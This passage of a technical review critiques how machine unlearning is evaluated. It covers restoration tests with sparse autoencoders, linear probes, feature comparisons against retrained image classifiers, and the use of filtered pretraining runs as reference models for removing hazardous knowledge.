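where $p$ is the share of a latent's activations that fall on birds and $r$ is the share of birds on which it fires. A latent that fires on 80% of birds, with 60% of its activations on birds, would score 0.69. They keep the 20 best latents for birds and the 40 best for gas pumps.

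As a check, they removed these latents from the original classifier's activations. Accuracy on birds fell by 95.0, 98.6 and 99.0 percentage points at layers 8, 9 and 10, and accuracy on gas pumps fell by 82.8, 96.4 and 98.8. Accuracy on the other classes changed by about half a point at most. So the original classifier needs these latents to recognise the class. They may not be specific to the features that distinguish birds, though, because the autoencoder for CIFAR-10 allows only 16 active latents at a time, so removing 20 could remove nearly everything it records about a patch of a bird photograph.

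For the restoration, the same image goes through the original and the unlearned model, and the autoencoder turns both sets of activations into latents. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the latents of the two models. If $f_j^{\text{bef}}$ is the value of a chosen latent in the original model and $f_j^{\text{aft}}$ its value in the unlearned one, the restored value is

$$\hat f_j=f_j^{\text{aft}}+\alpha\big(f_j^{\text{bef}}-f_j^{\text{aft}}\big),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

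The decoder converts the latents back into activations, and the unlearned model's remaining layers process them as usual. If the model recognizes birds again, the unlearning counts as suppression. Jang and colleagues reserve "deletion" for removing the class's representations from every layer.

The pairing step matches latents one to one, so each latent gets a partner even if no good match exists. A latent that unlearning destroyed could therefore be paired with an unrelated one. The paper doesn't report how similar the matched latents were.

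### Results for twelve methods

The table gives the percentage of forgotten-class images that each model classified correctly, before restoration and after restoration at layers 8, 9 and 10.

| Method | How it unlearns | Birds, before | Birds, restored at 8, 9, 10 | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored at 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Fine-tunes the pretrained model again, without the class | 0.0 | 95.7, 99.6, 99.4 | 0.0 | 43.4, 84.8, 99.0 |
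| Finetune | Trains further on the retain set | 46.9 | 45.9, 51.3, 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.7, 0.7, 84.7 |
| AdvNegGrad | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.0 | 1.0, 21.1, 82.0 |
| RandomLabel | Trains on wrong labels for the class | 0.0 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.0 | 4.3, 82.8, 99.8 |
| SalUn | Like RandomLabel, but changes only the weights that matter most for the class | 0.0 | 63.3, 72.8, 96.3 | 0.0 | 33.2, 97.1, 100 |
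| SCRUB | Imitates the original model except on the forget set | 6.0 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.0 | 0.3, 0.5, 95.9 |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent model on the forget set | 9.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.9, 7.4, 1.2 |
| L1-Sparse | Trains on the retain set while pushing weights to zero | 0.0 | 97.6, 99.1, 99.4 | 0.0 | 84.7, 91.2, 96.9 |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0.0 | 38.5, 86.7, 86.7 | 0.0 | 20.8, 51.6, 82.3 |
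| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter mainly to the forget set | 1.3 | 2.2, 26.4, 48.3 | 0.0 | 13.6, 21.6, 38.6 |
| CF-K | Fine-tunes only the last K layers on the retain set | 12.2 | 0.1, 0.9, 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2 |
| EU-K | Resets the last K layers and retrains them on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

At layer 10, eight of the twelve models recognise more than 80% of the forgotten class on both datasets. Jang and colleagues classify the methods used on these eight models as suppression. They describe EU-K as effective deletion and take the low scores of SSD, Bad-T and CF-K as a sign that these methods also alter the features themselves.

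A low restoration score doesn't establish that a class was deleted. The Finetune model still recognised 46.9% of birds without restoration, so it had information about them, yet restoration at layer 8 lowered its accuracy by a point.

Restoration also works better closer to the output. Across the three layers, the number of models above 80% rises from five to six to eight for birds, and from one to four to eight for gas pumps. Jang and colleagues think that class information concentrates in particular layers, earlier for the simpler CIFAR-10 and later for ImageNette. They describe CIFAR-10 restoration as peaking at layers 8 and 9, but in their table almost every CIFAR-10 method does at least as well at layer 10. A simpler explanation is that a signal added at layer 10 has fewer layers left to pass through that could alter it.

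All of this comes from one forgotten class per dataset, with no error bars.

### What a coefficient of ten does

With $\alpha=1$, the formula would copy the original value into the unlearned model. With $\alpha=10$, it sets the latent to $10f_j^{\text{bef}}-9f_j^{\text{aft}}$, which exceeds the original value whenever unlearning has weakened the latent. Some made-up values illustrate the size of this overshoot.

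| Effect of unlearning on the latent | Original value | Value after unlearning | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slightly weaker | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Gone | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Slightly stronger | 4 | 5 | −5 |

The push is therefore largest where the latent has disappeared and zero where it is intact. This is awkward for a test of whether the feature survived. A model that has lost its bird latents receives a bird signal ten times as strong as the original model ever produced. If its later layers still respond to that signal, the test counts this as suppression.

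Restoring the bird latents at layer 8 after unlearning with AdvNegGrad raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Restoring unchanged latents would have had no effect, so the latents must have differed between the two models, unless the autoencoder's reconstruction errors caused the jump. This is hard to reconcile with Jang and colleagues' conclusion that methods working through the loss or the output leave the intermediate representations intact. The latents may have weakened by a tenth or vanished, since restoring them could have raised accuracy this much in either case.

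So a recovery here shows only that the later layers can still turn a bird signal into the answer "bird". In Samanta and colleagues' toy network, by contrast, repairing the bias could only uncover what the network was already computing.

The paper does not report three checks that would make the test much more informative. The most direct is to report the unlearned model's own latent values on bird images, which the method already has to compute. The second is to repeat the experiment with $\alpha=1$, which would show how much the result depends on the overshoot. The third is to apply the toy network's control on target-absent inputs by writing the bird signal into photographs of dogs and trucks. AdvNegGrad, RandomLabel and SCRUB score exactly 100% at all three layers, which is a reason to suspect that those models would call the dogs and trucks birds too.

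### The model retrained without birds

The retrained model is the best control in the experiment, and the test classifies it as suppressed. Restoration at layer 9 raises its accuracy on birds from 0% to 99.6%, although its fine-tuning included no birds. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which gave the model robust features for birds and gas pumps that retraining on the retain set didn't remove.

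That is very plausible for the features, because ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of bird and ImageNette's classes come from the same family of photographs. The "retrained" model has therefore had information about birds, so it can serve as a reference only for removing what the CIFAR-10 birds added, not for erasing all knowledge of birds.

At layer 8 on ImageNette, restoration recovers 43.4% of gas pumps in the retrained model, but only 1.0% after AdvNegGrad, 4.3% after RandomLabel and 0.3% after SCRUB. Only L1-Sparse, at 84.7%, exceeds the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores exceed the retrained model's by a few points at most. Compared with this baseline, very little of the restored accuracy is evidence that a method failed to remove the influence of the forget set.

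Pretraining also leaves part of the result unexplained. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21K has no output for the CIFAR-10 label "bird", so fine-tuning presumably starts with a new ten-way output layer. The retain set contains only the other nine classes, so training on it doesn't teach the model to link bird features to the tenth output. Even perfect bird features therefore shouldn't by themselves produce the answer "bird" 99.6% of the time.

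The model may be choosing "bird" by elimination. Training lowers the bird output's score only on images of the nine other classes. A very large, unfamiliar signal might lower the scores for those nine classes and leave "bird" as the highest. Setting latents unrelated to birds to equally large values would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

### Why resetting layers gives zero

EU-K is the only method with a restored accuracy of 0% in every cell, and Jang and colleagues recommend resetting layers because of this result. The method comes from *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022). It freezes all but the last $K$ layers, resets those $K$ layers to random weights, and trains them on the retain set. CF-K freezes the same layers but trains the last $K$ from their existing weights.

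What the zeros mean depends on the value of $K$, which *Suppression or Deletion* doesn't state. The choice varies widely in other papers. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) changes only the final layer, while *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) uses $K=5$ and $K=10$.

Suppose $K$ is small, so that only layers after layer 10 restart. Layers 8 to 10 are then the same as in the original model, and every bird latent there has its original value. The difference in the restoration formula is therefore zero, so the intervention does nothing and accuracy stays at 0%. The test result would indicate perfect deletion even though the model's bird features are untouched.

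If $K$ is large enough to include layers 8 to 10, the latents probably do change. But the layers that read them were also reset to random weights and retrained without birds, so nothing in their training would teach them to use a signal in the original model's format. A score of 0% would then reflect these retrained layers, regardless of what the frozen layers below still compute.

The CF-K results make a small $K$ somewhat less likely. If both methods used the same small $K$, restoration should have had no effect on CF-K either, but the CF-K model's accuracy on birds went from 12.2% to 0.1% with restoration at layer 8 and to 27.2% at layer 10. Passing the activations through the autoencoder could also have caused those changes, since the reconstruction loses some detail. Running the model with the autoencoder in place and no latents altered would show whether it did.

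EU-K does not meet the paper's own definition of deletion in either case, because the definition covers all layers and the frozen layers keep their representation, as the fixed encoder did in the toy network. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues' own test gave them reason to be cautious about this. The test swaps the labels of some training images between two classes, then applies a method to unlearn the mislabelled images. Methods that changed only the last layer removed a small fraction of these images' influence, and the test could detect what remained in earlier layers.

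### Training a new classifier on the unlearned features

A different experiment tests how well a new classifier can use the unlearned model's unaltered features. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) freeze everything below the last layer and train a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The probe receives no signal from the original model, so the unlearned model alone computes the features it uses.

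The main experiments use ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. Gao and colleagues averaged their results over five to ten choices of what to forget. NegGrad+ works like gradient difference, and SVD removes directions associated with the forgotten class without any training. The table gives the probe's accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes.

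| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained from scratch | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
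| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 61.1% |

All six unlearned models scored below 0.5% on a single forgotten CIFAR-10 class with their own classifiers. Gao and colleagues interpret the large gap between these scores and the probe's accuracy as an illusion of unlearning. But the probe learns the forgotten class from labelled examples, and it can do so from good general features even if the model has never seen the class. The retrained model reaches 77.4% this way.

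NegGrad+, SVD and SCRUB fall below that figure, so their scores are not evidence that anything from the forget set survived. Random labels and SalUn are 15 points above it, which is evidence of retention. On one CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model scores higher than every unlearned model and the original. This may be partly because only images of the forgotten class are counted, so a probe that assigns too many images to that class gains accuracy.

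The clearest evidence comes from forgetting 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The retrained model's features support only 30.4% accuracy on the forgotten classes, while every unlearned model's features support at least 54.7%. SVD's result is weak evidence because its own classifier still labelled 59.0% of the forgotten images correctly, but the other five models' own classifiers scored below 10%. With so many classes removed, training on the remaining ones apparently no longer produces all the features needed to recognise the forgotten classes, so most of the extra features in the unlearned models must come from the original training.

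Gao and colleagues also tested a smaller vision transformer that had been pretrained on ImageNet. When it was retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, a probe on its features recognised 97.7% of that class, against 98.2% for the original model. Leaving the class out of training lowered the probe's accuracy by half a point, compared with about 17 points for the ResNet. The two networks differ in more than pretraining, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference, but the result fits the explanation in *Suppression or Deletion* that pretraining supplies the features. The half-point gap also means that a probe on a pretrained model can hardly distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning.

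### Forgetting in the last layer alone

Gao and colleagues trace the gap between the models' answers and their features to the last layer. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class tend to gather tightly around a class mean $\mu_k$, and the output weights $w_k$ for the class point along that mean. This pattern is called *neural collapse*. After unlearning, the weights of the retained classes still lined up with their means, while those of the forgotten class had turned away. For NegGrad, they prove that if the features stay fixed, the best weights for the forgotten class are

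$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The weights point in exactly the opposite direction from the class, so the more an image looks like a bird, the lower its bird score.

When allowed to change only the last layer, NegGrad+, random labels, SalUn, SCRUB and UNSIR all reached 0% accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. Their accuracy on the other classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.0% originally. Every feature below the last layer was identical to the original model's.

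This is certainly suppression, so it can be used to check other tests. A crosscoder at any earlier layer would correctly show nothing missing. The restoration test, however, would wrongly indicate erasure. The latents already have their original values, so restoring them changes nothing, accuracy stays at 0%, and the model gets the same score as EU-K.

The AdvNegGrad result also fits poorly with the reversed weights. If that method had reversed the output weights for birds, a much stronger bird signal should have made the answer "bird" less likely, yet accuracy rose to 100%. The proof assumes that features stay fixed, but they change in full unlearning, so the main change in those transformers may have happened earlier in the network. The Bad-T and CF-K results are more consistent with reversed weights, since adding the signal at layer 8 nearly eliminated their few remaining correct answers.

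Gao and colleagues remove the shortcut by setting each class's output weights to the mean of its current features and recomputing them after every pass through the data. Training can then lower the bird score only by changing the features. With UNSIR, this lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85.3% to 31.2%, at 91.8% accuracy on the other classes. Random labels and SalUn stayed at 85.7% and 84.7%, above the retrained model's 77.4%, although the paper says such methods consistently score below it. The classifiers of those two models also still recognised about 80% of the class. UNSIR's score is so far below the retrained model's that it suggests damage to features a network would develop without ever seeing the class.

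## Unlearned classifiers compared with retrained ones

UNSIR's low probe score looks like damage only because Gao and colleagues could compare it with a retrained model's score. Comparing an unlearned model with the original model shows which features changed, but not which should have. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) therefore compare the features of unlearned image classifiers with those of models retrained without the forget set.

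Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can reveal *missing* features, which only the retrained model has, and *extraneous* features, which only the unlearned model has. Only extraneous features could be evidence that forgotten information survived. A missing feature suggests that unlearning damaged the model or failed to teach it something it would have learned from the retain set alone.

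### Features that recur across training runs

Two retrained models never come out identical, because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Dolgova and colleagues therefore use 20 models of each kind and look for features that recur. They show every model the same images and record the activations just before the last layer. If $\tilde\Phi$ is the matrix of these activations, with one row per image and the average row subtracted, its singular value decomposition is

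$$\tilde\Phi=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term is one principal component. The vector $v_i$ is a direction in the model's activation space, $u_i$ lists each image's response along that direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the component's strength. Separately trained networks arrange their neurons differently, so their directions $v_i$ aren't comparable, but their response patterns $u_i$ are because they all refer to the same images. Two components from different models count as the same feature if they have the same response pattern, such as high on photographs of fish and low on everything else.

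In the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues take the 75 strongest principal components of each model, which explain at least 80% of the variance, and cluster those with similar response patterns. Each cluster is a feature with an average pattern $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$. These features are coarser than the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because a principal component responds to some degree to nearly every image and can mix several concepts. A rare concept may also account for too little variance to be in the top 75.

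To measure what an unlearning method misses, they take each feature of the retrained models and find its best correlation $\rho_t$ with any component of the 20 unlearned models. The penalty and the overall score are

$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min(1,\rho_t/\gamma)^2},\qquad D_{\text{missing}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation that counts as a full match. Suppose retraining gives two features, with strengths 4 and 1. If the unlearned models match the strong one fully and the weak one at half of $\gamma$, the penalties are 0 and 0.87, and the score is 0.21. If they lack the strong feature and match the weak one, the score is 0.97. Swapping the roles of the two groups gives $D_{\text{extra}}$, and the two-way measure combines them:

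$$D_{\leftrightarrow}^2=D_{\text{missing}}^2+\frac{\sum w_{\text{unl}}^2}{\sum w_{\text{retr}}^2}\,D_{\text{extra}}^2 .$$

A feature counts as recovered if a single component in any of the 20 unlearned models resembles it. The measure therefore describes what an unlearning method tends to produce, and an auditor could not use it to determine what one released model contains.

Using groups avoids a serious problem with single references. Independently retrained ResNet-56 models had rather low similarity to each other by centred kernel alignment. A model unlearned with the AMUN method was about as similar to a chosen retrained model as a second retrained model was. Someone with only one retrained model might have concluded that AMUN had reproduced retraining.

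### Why equal outputs are not enough

An unlearned model can give the same outputs as a retrained one but behave differently after further training. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, one update to the *prediction head* (the last linear layer) with all earlier layers frozen.

Suppose that on some image the retrained model has a representation of 1 and a head weight of 1, while the unlearned model has a representation of 2 and a head weight of 0.5. Both models output 1, so they receive the same gradient at the output, say 1. A step of size 0.1 lowers each weight by 0.1 times the representation. The retrained model's weight falls from 1 to 0.9, and its output falls to 0.9. The unlearned model's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and its output falls to $2\times0.3=0.6$.

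The general result covers $N$ images. Let $F_i^+$ be a model's outputs on all of them after one step on image $i$, $g_i$ the gradient at the output, $\eta$ the step size and $\Phi$ the activations before subtracting the average. If the two models' outputs agree beforehand and no $g_i$ is zero, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|F^+_{\text{retr},i}-F^+_{\text{unl},i}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\big\|\Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^\top-\Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^\top\big\|^2 .$$

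In the example, the left side is $0.3^2/0.1^2=9$ and the right side is $(1^2-2^2)^2=9$. Replacing $\Phi$ with $\tilde\Phi$ in the right side gives a lower bound on it that depends only on the features' response patterns and strengths, so any mismatch in features guarantees some divergence. The divergence is most visible when the gradients are large, as when a model relearns classes it currently gets wrong.

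But this kind of divergence isn't evidence of retained knowledge. In the example, the two representations contain the same information, but the unlearned model learns faster because its representation is twice as large. In a relearning test that counts training steps, an unlearned model could therefore learn faster than a retrained one even if nothing from the forget set remains.

The example also shows that the proposition depends on a feature's strength, whereas $D_{\leftrightarrow}$ adds no penalty for strength once the response patterns match. A feature at twice its proper strength would therefore score as fully recovered. Dolgova and colleagues checked strengths separately for the ten strongest features of the original models. Several unlearning methods had changed these strengths substantially, sometimes considerably more on forget-set images than on test images.

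### When retraining learns a new feature

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which erasing everything that came from the forget set does not reproduce retraining, because the forget set had kept the original model from learning something.

Each input contains a shortcut $s=cy$, which is the label $y$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) times a constant $c$, so it always gives the right answer. It also contains two random signs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, multiplied by a scale. In the retain set, the label equals the product $z_1z_2$ and the scale is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the forget set, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the label equals $-z_1z_2$ and the scale is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. The network is

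$$f=a\,s+\tfrac12(u^\top\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v^\top\tilde z)^2,$$

where $\tilde z$ holds the two scaled signs. The weight $a$ uses the shortcut, and the difference of squares can represent the product.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, 99% of the examples push the network towards the product with strength 0.01, and 1% push it the other way with strength 0.99. The two pushes cancel exactly, so a network trained on the full data learns only the shortcut. Retraining without the forget set removes the second push. The product feature then grows exponentially on a scale where the shortcut's weight grows only linearly, so the shortcut's share of the variance tends to zero. A method that only deletes features can't reproduce this, because the original model has no product feature to uncover.

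The theorem holds for any $\varepsilon$ below one half, but only in the limit of infinite training. The paper's formulas for the training path imply that, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and both $c$ and the starting size of the product weights set to 1, the product overtakes the shortcut after about 50,000 units of training time, where a unit is 1,000 steps of size 0.001. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it takes more than $10^{200}$ units, but only about 540 if the shortcut is also ten times weaker ($c=0.1$). A small deletion could therefore change what retraining learns in practice, but only if the shortcut gave a fairly weak signal.

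Dolgova and colleagues then analyze three unlearning methods, each starting from the shortcut solution. Training on random labels for the forget set leaves the shortcut $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ times as strong as the product, or 49.5 times for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Adding ordinary training on the retain set gives the same limit. Gradient ascent reaches the balance that retraining produces, but it takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch when the shortcut is strong or the initial weights are small.

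So a model can contain nothing that came from the forget set and still differ from the model that training without it would have produced. For hazardous knowledge, developers presumably only need to remove what came from the forget set, because an attacker can't recover a product feature that is missing. Matching the retrained model matters when the deletion is meant to correct bad data, since a forget set of mislabelled examples might have taught the original model to rely on the wrong cue.

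### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment uses ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100's 100 classes form 20 groups, and Dolgova and colleagues removed one class from each group, or 20% of the training data. The retrained models share the pretraining, so they can serve as a reference only for what the fine-tuning added. The same limit applies to the retrained transformer whose bird class returned under restoration.

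Finetune, random labels, SalUn and NegGrad+ work as in the experiments on smaller image sets. Influence unlearning (IU) directly estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set. ReprUnl explicitly changes the representation, AMUN is an adversarial method, and LTD comes from earlier work by Dolgova and Stich.

The last two columns of the table are for a different task, classifying photographs of 102 kinds of flower from the Flowers-102 dataset. Dolgova and colleagues froze each model's representation and trained a new head for this task. The fourth column gives $D_{\text{missing}}$ on those photographs.

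| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | Missing features on flowers | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original | not given | not given | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| IU | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| ReprUnl | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Finetune | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
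| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Across the eight unlearning methods, those with more missing features tend to have lower accuracy on flowers (a rank correlation of 0.93, calculated from the table), with NegGrad+ as the main exception. The flower results measure how much useful vision a method destroyed, and they don't measure forgetting. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, and IU, which still recognises every forgotten image, come closest to retraining in both flower columns.

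Forget-set accuracy isn't a good guide either. When Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on only the retain set, every model's forget-set accuracy fell to 0.0%, including IU's, because the new head never saw the forgotten classes.

On forget-set images, some methods' features stayed close to the original model's, while others moved far from them without getting much closer to those of the retrained models. None closely matched the retrained models. ReprUnl matched retraining best on ordinary accuracy measures, to within about one percentage point on average, but had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set. The original and retrained models differed about equally in each direction, so retraining had both dropped features and gained them.

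### Whether the mismatch predicts relearning

For the relearning test, Dolgova and colleagues froze each representation and trained a new head on the retain set plus half of the forget set. They measured accuracy on the whole forget set and compared it with that of retrained models given the same further training. This comparison accounts for what the new head learns from the examples themselves. Most of the relearning tests on language models didn't account for this.

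IU and the original model formed a separate group, which is consistent with both keeping the features that make the forgotten classes easy to recover. Among the other seven methods, those with a larger $D_{\leftrightarrow}$ on the forget set tended to have a larger gap from retraining. ReprUnl, for example, had one of the largest gaps.

The gap in this result is an absolute value, but its sign matters more for telling erasure from suppression. A model that recovers more than the retrained ones probably kept some of the forgotten material, while one that recovers less has probably lost features it needs to relearn the classes. The paper reports that methods deviated in both directions, with AMUN deviating in the opposite direction from SalUn. A large $D_{\leftrightarrow}$ therefore predicts that a model will relearn differently from a retrained one, but can't by itself show whether the model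 still holds the forgotten material. $D_{\text{extra}}$ would be a better candidate for that, ideally restricted to extraneous features that the original model also had.

Dolgova and colleagues then changed the features directly for four of the methods (SalUn, LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+). They paired each unlearned model with a retrained model from the same random seed. To remove an extraneous feature, they subtracted its component $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,u_iv_i^\top$ from the unlearned model's activations. To supply a missing one, they added the retrained model's responses for that feature. They made these changes in four steps, each covering another quarter of the measured mismatch, and trained a new head after every step.

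For all four methods, the unlearned model's behaviour moved closer to that of a retrained model. For SalUn, adding missing features closed most of the gap on photographs of flowers and on a second set showing cats and dogs. Removing extraneous features and adding missing ones together substantially reduced the relearning gap, including on forget-set images that were not used to choose the changes.

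These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but part of the result is unsurprising. The new head can read responses that the retrained model computed, so it has an obvious way to behave more like that model. The control doesn't fully deal with this problem, because its random features are projections of the unlearned model's own activations onto random directions. On the flower task, a linear head could already compute such features. A stricter control would add responses from the retrained model that the unlearned model already matches.

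The removals are more relevant to suppression. For SalUn, removing the extraneous features and adding only random ones also reduced the relearning gap, though by less than the full correction did. This suggests that the extraneous features accounted for some of the difference between SalUn and retraining. For AMUN, the same control made the gap larger, which supports the idea that AMUN's problem was missing features.

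The pattern also appeared in ResNet-56 models trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. In one version, the forget set was the 4.64% of images that showed sea animals with a blue border or plants with a green one. This resembles the shortcut construction, since colour is an easy cue for these classes. Methods again differed in their features despite similar ordinary scores, although the measure covers all features together and doesn't isolate one for colour. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, most methods stayed so close to the original model that Dolgova and colleagues avoid ranking them.

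### Stand-ins for a retrained language model

Pretraining a large language model 20 times without a forget set is impractical as a way to check an unlearning method, but a retrained reference can be feasible in smaller experiments. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, continued the pretraining of nine language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters to teach them invented facts. They then created a reference for each model by repeating the same training without the facts to be forgotten.

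Their results support using several retrained models as references. Repeating the retraining changed the loss on individual facts by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, and by 2.92 nats in the least stable model family. (One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) An unlearned model that differs from one retrained model by less than this variation may be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

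They also found that matching the reference on familiar prompts can hide surviving knowledge. Some unlearned models gave nearly the same outputs as the reference on prompts from their training, but on rewordings of the facts they were meant to forget, their loss was on average 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned those facts. Unlike the divergence in the one-step example, this lower loss is direct evidence of retention, because a larger representation can't make a model assign higher probability to the right answers.

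Matching a retrained model is also different from knowing nothing about the subject. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that the official retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten authors, compared with about 8 nats on new questions that no model had trained on. They attribute the difference to the style of the retained biographies, which lets a model infer much of what the forgotten ones contain. If unlearned models had been required to reach the loss measured on the new questions, all of them would have failed, and so would the retrained model.

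A few research groups have already trained suitable pairs of models from scratch. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs with one and eight billion parameters. In each pair, one model was trained on ordinary web text and the other on nearly the same text in the same order, with added book passages, biographies and test questions making up at most 0.08% of the tokens. The ordinary model is almost an exact retrained reference for unlearning all the additions, but a worse one for unlearning a few biographies, because it also lacks the other additions. Wei and colleagues also chose at random which texts to leave out and how often to repeat the rest, so the texts left out can serve as controls within a single model.

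Models pretrained on filtered data could play this role for hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats, and suggest using them to test unlearning. Their filter discarded any pretraining document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible for safety but makes the filtered model an imperfect reference. It may lack features for harmless biology, and a model that had unlearned only the dangerous material would then appear to have extra features.

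A filter can also miss text it should remove. The filtered model then has features it shouldn't have, and the same features in an unlearned model would look legitimate. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give a reason to take this seriously in *DETER*. They removed the most medical 20% of the tokens from a training set, then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biological-threat text. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which depends partly on vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model can answer questions. A filtered model may therefore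 count as never having learned the subject by one measure but not by the other.

The same experiment includes models that relearn more slowly than the filtered reference. Glarou and Jaggi added occasional gradient ascent on medical documents throughout the pretraining of another filtered model, which needed 2.09 million tokens to relearn, about 20 times as many as the reference. Relearning speed alone can't show whether this model was slower because the ascent removed medical knowledge that got past the filter, or because it left the model without features that help it learn medicine, as unlearning seems to have done in AMUN's image classifiers.

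The two-way comparison could help here, because comparing response patterns doesn't require the models to share neurons or a dictionary. Researchers could run the same biology text through an unfiltered model, its unlearned version and a filtered model, and look for features that the first two share and the third lacks. With only one filtered model, they couldn't tell how many of those differences arise by chance between training runs. They would also have to separate features that carry hazardous facts from those that reflect harmless biology the filter removed. One way to do that would be to test the unlearned model on hazardous and harmless biology questions, with and without each feature.

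## Unlearning by suppressing the sparse features themselves

Dolgova and colleagues used features to check unlearning methods that had optimised something else. Several newer methods use features to do the unlearning. They find the dictionary latents that respond to the forgotten subject and suppress them, either each time the model runs or permanently, by changing its weights. Comparing the models before and after unlearning with the same dictionary will then show that those latents are inactive. But because the method suppressed them deliberately, their inactivity isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

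### Why a silenced latent is weak evidence

An observation helps to decide between erasure and suppression only if it is more likely under one than under the other. In the form of Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{erased}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{silent})}=\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{erased})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{suppressed})}\times\frac{P(\text{erased})}{P(\text{suppressed})}.$$

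Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent the unlearning method didn't target becomes inactive in 95% of erasures and 60% of suppressions. Finding it inactive then multiplies the odds of erasure by about 1.6. If the method instead trains the latent to be inactive, it will be inactive in nearly every case of either kind, so finding it inactive barely changes the odds.

Training can also keep a latent at zero without removing the information it represents. Suppose a latent's score before ReLU is $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the activation vector, and that this score is 3 on texts where one answer is true and 2 on texts where another is. Training that shifts every such activation by the same amount along $w$ could lower both scores by 4, to $-1$ and $-2$. ReLU then sets the latent to zero on all of these texts, but a probe on $h$ can separate the two answers as easily as before. The output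 bias hid feature B in the same way in Samanta and colleagues' toy network.

An early experiment fits this account. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the model still answered the questions when the chosen latents were set to zero, and that unlearning required setting them to large negative values. A dictionary latent never takes a negative value by itself, which suggests that the stronger intervention worked by disturbing the activations.

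### Suppressing a French feature in Gemma 3

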